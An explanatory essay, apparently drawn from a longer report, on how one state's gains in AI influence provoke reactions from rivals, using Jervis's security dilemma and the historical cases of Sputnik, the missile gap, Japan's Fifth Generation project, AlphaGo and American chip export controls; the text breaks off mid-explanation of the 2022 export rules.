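# How a gain or loss of influence over AI changes what other states do

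## Why one state's gains in AI change what others do

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, which lead its development. Both governments expect AI to bring wealth and military strength, and each watches the other's progress. When one gains ground, the other may spend more, cut off supplies, rewrite its safety rules or ask for talks, and countries that depend on either may look for a supply of their own. These reactions are side effects of the gain, distinct from what the gaining state does with its own AI. Side effects can be larger than the gain itself. For example, a country that moves six months ahead, and so frightens its rival into doubling its spending, may end up worse off than if it had not advanced.

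### Four kinds of influence

Influence over AI here means a state's hold on the best models, the chips that run them, the users who depend on them, or the rules that govern them. These often don't move together, although people speak of a country being "ahead in AI" as though they did.

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, yet no Taiwanese company builds a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The strongest models aren't built in the European Union either, but its AI Act of 2024 binds American companies that sell there. A country can also gain users without having the best model. In a September 2026 debate announcement, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasted the closed models of the most innovative American labs with increasingly capable open-weight models from China (CNAS, 2026). Anyone can download, run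 and modify an open-weight model. A developer in Brazil who builds a product on a Chinese model adds to China's influence over users, even while the best model in the world is American.

Whether a policy counts as a gain for a state can depend on which kind of influence over AI is being measured. The American government has let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this loosening as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. The sales keep Chinese customers on American hardware, but they also give Chinese labs more computing power to improve their models. Refusing the sales would reverse both effects.

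The American and Chinese governments may be competing for different things. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that panellists cautioned against picturing a simple or symmetric race. They said American firms often stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy gives more weight to spreading AI through existing industries. A lead in models also doesn't give a state power by itself. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers the case of a country that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The country would still have to apply AGI to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

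"The West" consists of several governments and a number of companies, and their interests differ. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so American efforts to keep those machines out of China need Dutch cooperation, and the Dutch government has to weigh ASML's lost sales. An American ally that runs its hospitals or its army on American models gains from American progress but also becomes more vulnerable to losing access to those models. Nvidia profits from selling chips abroad, whereas a lab that competes with Chinese models may profit when those chips are not exported. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a position that serves Meta as well as the United States. China's priorities are also mixed. CNAS describes its approach to AGI as a messy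 mix, with AGI rising on Beijing's list of priorities but not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

### What a state can do in response

A government that sees a rival gain has seven main options, and it can take several at once.

- It can speed up. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. In January 2025 President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to accelerate the building of AI infrastructure.
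- It can deny the rival inputs, chiefly through export controls, which are government limits on selling or giving technology to foreigners. The Biden administration issued new ones on chips and models in its last months, with the aim, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, of starving other would-be AI powers of critical hardware and software.
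- It can guard its own technology, by tightening security at laboratories, limiting who may use a model, or trying to prevent distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy so far than in the nuclear arms race.
- It can change its safety rules, in either direction. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win. A government that took a rival's new model as evidence of what such systems can do might instead tighten its rules at home.
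- It can build an independent supply, or sovereign AI: models, chips and data centres that no foreign government can switch off.
- It can turn to sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the American-Chinese race as a series of strategic interactions, starting from a simple game that the two sides play only once. In that first game mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.
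- It can negotiate. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

CNAS advises American policymakers to combine these options by keeping American technology out of China's AI effort, opening diplomatic channels with Beijing, and preparing to steal AGI if China builds it first. But a government may not be able to do all of this at once. Preparing to steal from a state makes talks with it harder, and Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes joint work on safety much harder.

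### The security dilemma

A rival's gain can alarm a state even when the rival intends no harm. The standard explanation comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who began *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) from the premise that no authority above states can enforce their promises to one another. A peaceful government cannot guarantee that it or its successors will stay peaceful. (Similarly, a rising state cannot guarantee how it will use its future strength. This is called the commitment problem, and it is one reason some strategists consider sabotage.) Each state therefore prepares for what others might do, and its preparations usually give it the means to hurt someone. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid any coast and cut any country off from its trade and colonies. Germany therefore had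 reason to fear the British fleet whatever the British intended.

The problem gets worse when the neighbour arms in reply. The first state knows that its own arms are for defence and assumes that everyone else knows it too, so it reads the reply as proof of hostility. Jervis gives the example of a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered the suggestion that another country might feel threatened by quoting the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

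Jervis put the choice in the form of a game. Two states each decide whether to hold back or to arm. In the version called the Stag Hunt, each likes mutual restraint best (write its value as *CC*), then arming alone (*DC*), then both arming (*DD*), and likes least to be the only one that held back (*CD*). Restraint is everybody's first choice, so only distrust can defeat it. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, comparing the expected payoffs shows that restraint is the better bet when

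*p* > (*DD* − *CD*) / [(*CC* − *DC*) + (*DD* − *CD*)].

As an illustration, a state might value mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, both sides arming at 2 and being left behind at 1. It should then hold back if it thinks the other state is more likely than not to do the same. If being left behind were much worse, at −7 instead of 1, with the other values unchanged, the state would need to be more than 90% sure that the other would hold back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where arming alone ranks above mutual restraint, no degree of trust is enough to justify restraint if the two sides meet only once.

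Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, so beliefs about the value of an AI lead matter a great deal. Some think that the first state to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could dominate all others. For a government that believes this, being left behind is close to the worst possible outcome. A government that expects a lead of a few months to bring some extra exports can wait. Americans split in the same way over the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme warned that if the Soviet Union got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", while opponents thought the American margin was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead.

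Unlike in older arms races, two states that race to develop AI may both lose control of what they build. By Jervis's reasoning, a worse outcome from mutual racing should strengthen the case for restraint, but only if leaders believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

The severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough, a state answers its rival's extra $10 billion with $5 billion, the rival responds with $2.5 billion, and the increases shrink until the total approaches $20 billion. If it takes $1.50, each increase is larger than the last. When attack has the advantage, states are also more tempted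 to strike first in a crisis.

The other condition is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress cannot march into a neighbour's territory. States that can protect themselves with fortresses frighten nobody by building them, and a state that buys something else gives warning of its plans. Jervis combined the two conditions into four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
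|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell the preparations apart | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and crises reward the first strike. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma remains, but in a milder form. Most periods of history belong here. |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma, though aggression is still possible. Aggressors give warning. | Doubly stable. |

It is partly unclear where AI belongs in the table. Some analysts reviewed by Rendall and colleagues expect it to favour attack, for instance by helping to invent biological weapons or find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. There may be no single answer, because *offence* and *defence* can refer to the incentive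 to attack, the damage done or the effort required. For cyber conflict, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that defining one overall balance is probably not feasible.

Offensive and defensive preparations are hard to tell apart in AI. Tools that find flaws in software help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI for defence may also speed up offence. Jervis observed that a new railway near a border alarms the neighbours most when it has no commercial value, because then only an army could want it. A data centre nearly always has commercial value, so a rival learns little about its purpose from its construction, and a government with military plans need not hide the building. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to avoid calling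 AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, although a race in its military uses could be part of that competition. AI therefore belongs in the upper row of the table, but the column is disputed.

### Does firmness provoke, or does weakness invite?

The security dilemma explains why a state might react, but not how its rival should handle the reaction. Two views predict opposite results, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout based on Jervis's work, compares them. On the spiral view, one state punishes another in the belief that punishment will improve its behaviour, but the target becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, until a small quarrel has become a large one. On the deterrence view, the mistake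 is to give way. The other side infers that threats work, makes further demands, and ignores the warning when its opponent finally stands firm.

If the spiral view is right, tighter American chip controls should make China spend more on its own chips and trust American offers less. The deterrence view predicts that tighter controls would make China more willing to bargain, and that relaxing them would lead it to ask for more concessions.

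The handout also lists circumstances that favour one view or the other. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, when it is an aggressor and knows it, when its demands are illegitimate, and when the concession itself helps it take more. China is certainly strong, and selling it chips fits the last condition fairly well, since a chip sold this year can still train models next year. China's aims are harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. If they are right, American firmness could push China into racing.

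Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, thought the two views disagree mostly about the adversary's intentions. He also thought that states overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it, which is a weak reason to lean towards the spiral view when evidence is thin. But British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler's grievances were limited, and the policy they based on that belief helped bring about a war that devastated Europe.

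A series of escalating moves also does not show whether the moves created a conflict, as in a spiral, or revealed one that already existed. The United States and Japan answered each other's measures with harsher ones throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis reads this exchange as mostly revealing an existing conflict, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its domination of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow it. A sequence of chip controls and Chinese countermeasures could be interpreted either way.

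### Perceived gains, and four questions

Leaders act on how vulnerable they think they are, and they may be wrong. In 1914 Europe's generals believed that attack had the advantage, so they hurried to strike first. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Jervis argues that the powers could have been in the safest case in his table if they had understood the weapons they already owned. He made a similar point about nuclear arsenals, that having more missiles matters in bargaining if either side believes it does.

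States can misjudge a rival's progress in AI more easily than its ships or missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese models is usually given in months, but satellites can't photograph it. Some people also gain from making the gap look small or dangerous. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry, and Rendall and colleagues compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Beliefs about what a lead would bring matter as well. In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith ran for the research organisation RAND (*Infinite Potential*, 2025), participants who thought that AGI would give the first mover an advantage argued for a more aggressive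 response. A state may also overlook or disbelieve a rival's real advance, and so not respond to it.

Any episode in which one state gained or lost influence over AI raises four questions. What changed, and in which of the four kinds of influence? What did the other side believe had changed? What did the other side then do, and which government or company did it? Would it have done the same anyway?

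The hardest thing to show is that a state acted because of another state's gain. American companies would build data centres for profit even if China had no AI industry, and a government that wants to cut regulation may cite a foreign threat to justify a decision it had already made. Some evidence comes from the timing of a decision, from plans that predate the rival's gain, and from the conduct of countries that faced no such rival. Motive is harder to establish. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, warned that the same hostile act can come from fear of loss or hope of gain, and that historians need the archives to tell which. Most of the archives on AI decisions in Beijing and Washington will stay closed for decades.

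## American reactions to Sputnik in 1957 and to Japan's computer programme in 1982

Many government records on two earlier technology scares are now open, so historians can compare what American leaders feared with what was true. In 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, and many American politicians concluded that it was also ahead in nuclear missiles. In the early 1980s Japan announced a plan to build computers that could reason, and officials in the United States and Europe feared for their own computer industries. The Soviet missile lead was almost entirely imaginary, and the Japanese computers never found a market. Both scares nevertheless led to large new programmes, and some of the agencies founded after Sputnik still exist.

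### The alarm over Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a polished metal ball that weighed 184 pounds and sent out a radio signal. It was harmless, but a rocket that could lift it into orbit could presumably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) shortly before the launch. Within about a month of the launch, it sent up a second Sputnik, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog.

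The launch of Sputnik was weaker evidence of a Soviet lead than it seemed. Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told President Dwight Eisenhower that the US Army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The administration had given the satellite work to a separate Navy project, Vanguard, partly to keep it from interfering with work on missiles. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 study of Eisenhower's leadership, the Soviet rocket had to be powerful because Soviet engineers could not yet make their instruments small and light. Soviet guidance systems also lagged behind American ones.

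Polls from the time don't support the many accounts of a national panic over Sputnik. In one survey, 13% of Americans thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed such surveys a year later at a Washington seminar, recorded in NASA's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). He concluded that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington, where officials took their cue from the newspapers and overestimated the public's concern. Some of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. Democrats could use it against a popular president, and defence companies and scientists could hope for government money. Less than two weeks after the launch, the US Information Agency concluded, in an analysis published by NASA, that near-hysteria in the United States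 was making friendly countries more worried.

Eisenhower then received a frightening report from a panel he had appointed in April, six months before Sputnik, to study shelters against nuclear attack. The panel, usually named after its chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, went well beyond that assignment. In *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), delivered on 7 November, it warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to strike American bombers while they were almost completely vulnerable. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. These and other urgent military measures would cost $3–5 billion a year for five years. The panel also recommended nationwide fallout shelters, which would cost about $22.5 billion.

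The shelters were purely defensive, but Eisenhower's advisers worried about how other countries would interpret them. The State Department has published the minutes of their January 1958 debate as *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that if the shelters would strengthen deterrence, the Soviet Union might attack before they were finished. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought that a programme too expensive for the allies to match would strain the alliances. Budget officials calculated that the military measures were affordable but adding the shelters would produce a five-year deficit of $19 billion. The council asked for more studies, and the United States never built the system.

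Eisenhower held the increase in the defence budget to about $2 billion and thought even that unnecessary. Missile spending had already grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had convinced him that the Soviet Union was not preparing to deploy ICBMs, but he would not reveal the flights to defend himself.

Three other responses lasted longer. On 7 February 1958 the Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to run military space projects, which critics thought had suffered from rivalry between the armed services. On 29 July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, although he had at first wanted to leave space to the military. NASA's spending reached about $5.9 billion a year by 1966, more than 4% of the federal budget. On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which his administration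 had proposed as a four-year programme costing $1.6 billion. It paid for student loans and for science, mathematics and language teaching, and authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three.

The United States would probably have adopted part of the education programme without Sputnik. Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to mathematics and science teaching before the launch, because disputes over racial segregation were blocking their bill to build classrooms. After the launch, Senate committee clerk Stewart McClure suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

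### The missile gap

The main argument for building many more American missiles was that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) and later estimates published by the State Department show that American intelligence agencies repeatedly lowered their figures for Soviet missiles.

| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
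| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | possibly 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers |
| September 1961 | the present | 10–25 launchers |
| October 1963 | the first generation of ICBMs, in retrospect | 4 launchers at one site |

The last figure comes from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*. By 1961, the Soviet Union had therefore deployed less than a hundredth of the number of ICBMs forecast in 1957. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, notes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

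The analysts went wrong because they could not watch most Soviet territory and decided that finding no missile sites did not mean there were none. In August 1960 they could not positively identify any operational site outside the test range, but *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* still gave three projections for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 launchers. The Air Force preferred 700, while the Army and Navy preferred 200. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative and that disregarding it led to overestimates.

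The Army's low estimates of Soviet missile numbers were right, but colleagues discounted them. At a forum recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan explained that these colleagues suspected the Army and Navy of having their own motives, since a larger American missile programme would mostly have benefited the Air Force. The Air Force had the opposite interest, and its estimates were wrong. An agency's interest in an estimate is a reason to check it, but does not show whether it is correct. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, came closer to the truth.

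The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and he told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. According to the historian John Prados, Khrushchev also had a spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs who could see the intelligence estimates, so he could learn what the Americans believed. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to wait for a better one.

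Senator John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. That year the CIA's director refused to give senators the latest estimate of Soviet missiles, so Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. According to Prados, newspapers reported the answer as an admission that the Soviet Union led by three to one.

Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, were the main evidence that settled the question. Kaplan says that leading officials knew by about March 1961 that the United States was ahead. The agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet missiles in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published in September 1961, although the Air Force still put the total at about 50.

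The correction did not stop the build-up. By then the spending and the plans had supporters who wanted them whether or not the missile gap was real. Kaplan recalls that the White House wanted 600 of the new Minuteman missiles, the Joint Chiefs 2,000 and the Air Force's bomber command 10,000. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara settled on 1,000, and told Kennedy that this was the lowest number he could get the Chiefs to accept.

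### Cuba and the test ban

The end of the missile gap was a loss for Khrushchev, who had relied on American ignorance to deter the United States by bluffing and now needed another way to do so. In October 1961 Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library forum, found it odd that nobody in the administration had proposed telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedys had a back channel to him. In Naftali's account, the speech left Khrushchev feeling exposed, and he decided to put pressure on the United States around the world in 1962. That autumn American planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

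Putting missiles in Cuba made military sense for the Soviet Union. The September 1961 estimate was that it had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. A missile with a range of 1,100 nautical miles could not reach the United States from Soviet territory, but it could reach Washington from Cuba.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Khrushchev told his new ambassador to Cuba that the missiles were there to save the revolution, according to an account published by the History News Network. This explanation is plausible, because the Americans had already backed one failed invasion, at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. But the ambassador would have to win Fidel Castro's agreement, so Khrushchev had reason to stress Cuba's defence when briefing him. Air Force Magazine (2012) puts more weight on Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak. Sergey Radchenko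 and Vladislav Zubok, who used Russian military documents declassified in 2022, describe the deployment as a poorly planned gamble, according to the Wilson Center. McNamara thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all and the Joint Chiefs disagreed, but neither view settles what Khrushchev expected from them.

These motives are compatible, and the missile imbalance probably contributed without being enough on its own. The earlier American reaction also contributed more directly. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* lists the missile-gap myth among the reasons the United States put missiles in Europe. The American missiles in Turkey then gave Khrushchev a precedent, and Kennedy ended the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove them. Measures the United States took against a Soviet lead that did not exist thus helped to cause the crisis, much as the spiral model would predict.

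In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Prados believes that Kennedy was unwilling to pursue arms control seriously until after the crisis. Naftali disagrees, because Kennedy had privately offered Khrushchev better terms in 1961 than he was offering in public. Those talks stalled over how many inspections each side would allow, and Khrushchev wanted a settlement over Berlin first. The 1963 treaty avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests legal. The fright of 1962 probably also made both leaders more willing to compromise.

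The Soviet Union also kept building ICBMs. It had an estimated 105–120 launchers in operation by October 1963, and more than the United States by the early 1970s. Kaplan suggests that the 1,000 Minutemen may have spurred this, while others think the Soviet Union would have built as many anyway. The 1963 estimate gives some support to both views. American analysts then saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, but a new generation of missiles was already going into service.

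### Prestige

Sputnik also damaged American prestige, which a state can lose without becoming less safe. Prestige depends heavily on doing something first and in public. The United States had put 31 satellites into orbit by the end of 1960, but they could not undo the impression left by Sputnik and by the Vanguard rocket that exploded on its launch pad in December 1957 while reporters watched.

Prestige is also hard to share. After the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, Kennedy secretly offered Khrushchev a joint space programme. Naftali says Khrushchev refused because the Soviet Union thought it could compete and did not want to give up a field in which it was winning such admiration. Kennedy then committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon, which cost about $25 billion. Eisenhower had never seen the point of such a contest, and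 in 1958 had told Republican leaders, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!"

A race for prestige wastes money if the prize has no other use, but it may be safer than an arms race, because neither side's Moon rocket threatens the other's missiles. But the two kinds of race can be hard to separate. The rocket that launched Sputnik won the Soviet Union admiration, which Khrushchev used to make his missile claims believable, and it was also a weapon. An AI model can likewise win admiration and have military uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites work by Barnhart that treats the space race as a possible parallel to American-Chinese rivalry in AI.

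### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's computer programme never threatened anyone's survival. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project at a Tokyo conference in October 1981 and started it in April 1982. The first four generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with very large numbers of components. The fifth was meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. Japan also hoped to show that it could invent technology as well as improve on other countries' inventions.

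The project relied on parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, and logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. The goal was a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion such inferences a second, thousands of times more than existing computers.

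Early reports put the budget of Japan's programme at about $850 million over ten years. The government spent a little over $400 million, and companies contributed less than planners had hoped. The largest American technology companies now spend more on data centres and equipment in a day than the Japanese government spent on the whole programme.

Foreigners took the plan seriously because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national effort. Like some of the best-informed people who warned of a missile gap, Feigenbaum had a stake in the alarm. He knew the field as well as anyone, but he had also co-founded companies that sold expert systems, which are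 programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying hand-written rules.

Western governments and companies responded with four main programmes.

| Programme | Period | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion from the government | Advances in parallel computers and machine vision, but no thinking machines |
| MCC, United States | Founded in 1982; members voted to dissolve it in 2000 | Tens of millions of dollars a year, mainly from member companies | Research on chips and software, but few successful products |
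| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million came from the government | Stronger university research, but no recovery of the British computer industry |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984–1998 | About 1.5 billion European currency units in its first phase, half of it public | Lasting research links across borders, but continued dependence on foreign computers |

Under its Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA promised the armed services a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The vehicle drove itself slowly along a test road in Colorado before DARPA ended the project, though related work at Carnegie Mellon University contributed to later self-driving cars. A logistics program that grew out of DARPA's AI research helped plan military transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Officials later said that it had repaid all of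 DARPA's spending on AI, but this was the agency's own assessment. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that the initiative produced real technical successes without achieving machine intelligence.

MCC, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, was a consortium of American companies that normally competed. Antitrust law made such cooperation risky, and in 1984 Congress passed a law that reduced the legal risk of joint research. MCC's best-known AI project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down human common sense as millions of rules. It continued for decades without producing anything close to human understanding.

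Britain's Alvey programme was more clearly a reaction to the Japanese project than the European Commission's ESPRIT was. British officials attended the Tokyo conference, and Alvey followed quickly. It also revived a field for which the government had cut support in the 1970s. Some version of ESPRIT would probably have existed without the Fifth Generation project, because the Commission had begun bringing large electronics companies together before the project started and was also worried about American companies, above all IBM.

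The Japanese project ended in 1992, apart from a small follow-on programme. Its researchers had built working parallel computers and trained many young engineers, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that the special machines offered customers little advantage. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The researchers were right that AI would need many processors working in parallel, but the great advances came later from neural networks, which learn from data, and owed little to hand-written rules. The Western programmes set up in response to Japan partly repeated its mistake, because they had also invested in expert systems, which rely on such rules.

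Americans had reacted to Japan's plan before Japan had built anything. Today a foreign model's abilities are easier to check, because outsiders can test it as soon as its developer releases it. Unreleased models are harder to assess, much as Soviet missiles were before the Corona spy satellites. Japan was also an American ally, and its project was fairly open to foreign researchers, so a false alarm could waste money but was unlikely to start a war. A similar mistake about China would be more dangerous.

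### Did the alarms do more harm than good?

In an interview for Sputnik's fiftieth anniversary (Begley, *The Real Sputnik Story*), the historian Walter McDougall called the American response an "ill-conceived spasmodic reaction" to a humiliation that posed no immediate threat. American Heritage takes the opposite view, that Sputnik energised the United States in a way that eventually did the Soviet Union great harm. Sputnik is still a popular comparison, and in 2025 many commentators called the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment".

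The strongest evidence that the alarm did good is in research and education. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* credits ARPA's university contracts of 1960 with helping to establish materials science, and the agency later paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. A US Senate history, reproduced on Time.Graphics, credits the education act's loans with helping college enrolment grow from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. That growth overstates Sputnik's effect, since baby boomers were reaching college age, but many students did depend on the loans. The computing programmes of the 1980s also trained researchers and supported work on parallel machines, though it is less clear that the Japanese threat made the money do more good.

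The extra missiles are harder to justify than the science fellowships. Training physicists was useful whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead, but the argument for hundreds of extra missiles depended heavily on a missile gap that did not exist. The missiles also frightened the Soviet Union, unlike the fellowships. On this evidence, McDougall is mostly right about the weapons and American Heritage is mostly right about the science. Eisenhower's policy of accepting the fellowships while resisting the extra missiles looks better now than it did to his critics.

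Eisenhower could pay for laboratories without ordering more missiles. A government worried about Chinese AI would find it harder to separate science from weapons, because the same data centres can serve research and cyberattacks. Eisenhower could also limit how many missiles the country bought, since the government was the only customer, whereas private companies decide on much of the investment in AI.

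## China's response to AlphaGo and to American chip controls

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that began in China thousands of years ago. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. That July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many writers treat the plan as a reaction to the defeats, similar to the American reaction to Sputnik.

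In a much larger case, the United States began limiting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, using a lead it already had. China's responses have included stockpiling, subsidies and cuts in the supply of metals that American factories need.

### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

The case that AlphaGo prompted China's AI plan rests on timing and two anonymous sources. The investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in *China*, an extract from his book *AI Superpowers*, that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. Quartz reports that two professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats played a role.

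The match against Ke Jie came too late to have started the plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, finished the text on 8 July 2017, six weeks after the match. A document that sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and needs approval from many ministries takes longer than that to prepare. The government had already added "AI 2.0" to its list of major research projects in February. The computer scientist Yunhe Pan had made proposals under that name in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), and he later chaired the plan's advisory committee.

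The Chinese government included AI in its "Internet Plus" plan in July 2015, before either AlphaGo match, according to a table of policies in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI by then. When the government named four of them to a "national team" in 2017, it assigned them projects they were already running. Of the two matches, Lee Sedol's defeat is more likely to have prompted new policy, since a three-year AI programme followed two months later.

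The plan's translators explained it mostly by domestic politics. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers traces it to China's tradition of central planning, while Paul Triolo and Graham Webster point to a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. Foreign competition also mattered, but it went beyond AlphaGo. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan refers to the AI strategies of "the world's major developed countries", and the White House had published one in October 2016. AlphaGo probably helped persuade senior officials that AI was important and sped up a plan that China would have written anyway.

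The State Council also conceded in the plan that China lacked high-end chips. Five years later, the United States exploited that weakness by restricting China's access to such chips.

### What the rules barred, and how Nvidia designed around them

Washington had used China's dependence on foreign chips before. In 2018 it nearly put the telecoms company ZTE out of business by cutting off its supply of American parts, and between 2019 and 2020 it cut Huawei off from American technology and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best chips. Those measures punished particular companies, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a wider aim. He said the United States had once tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

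The rules of 7 October 2022 covered the whole country. They required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that passed two thresholds. One was a score for computing speed:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

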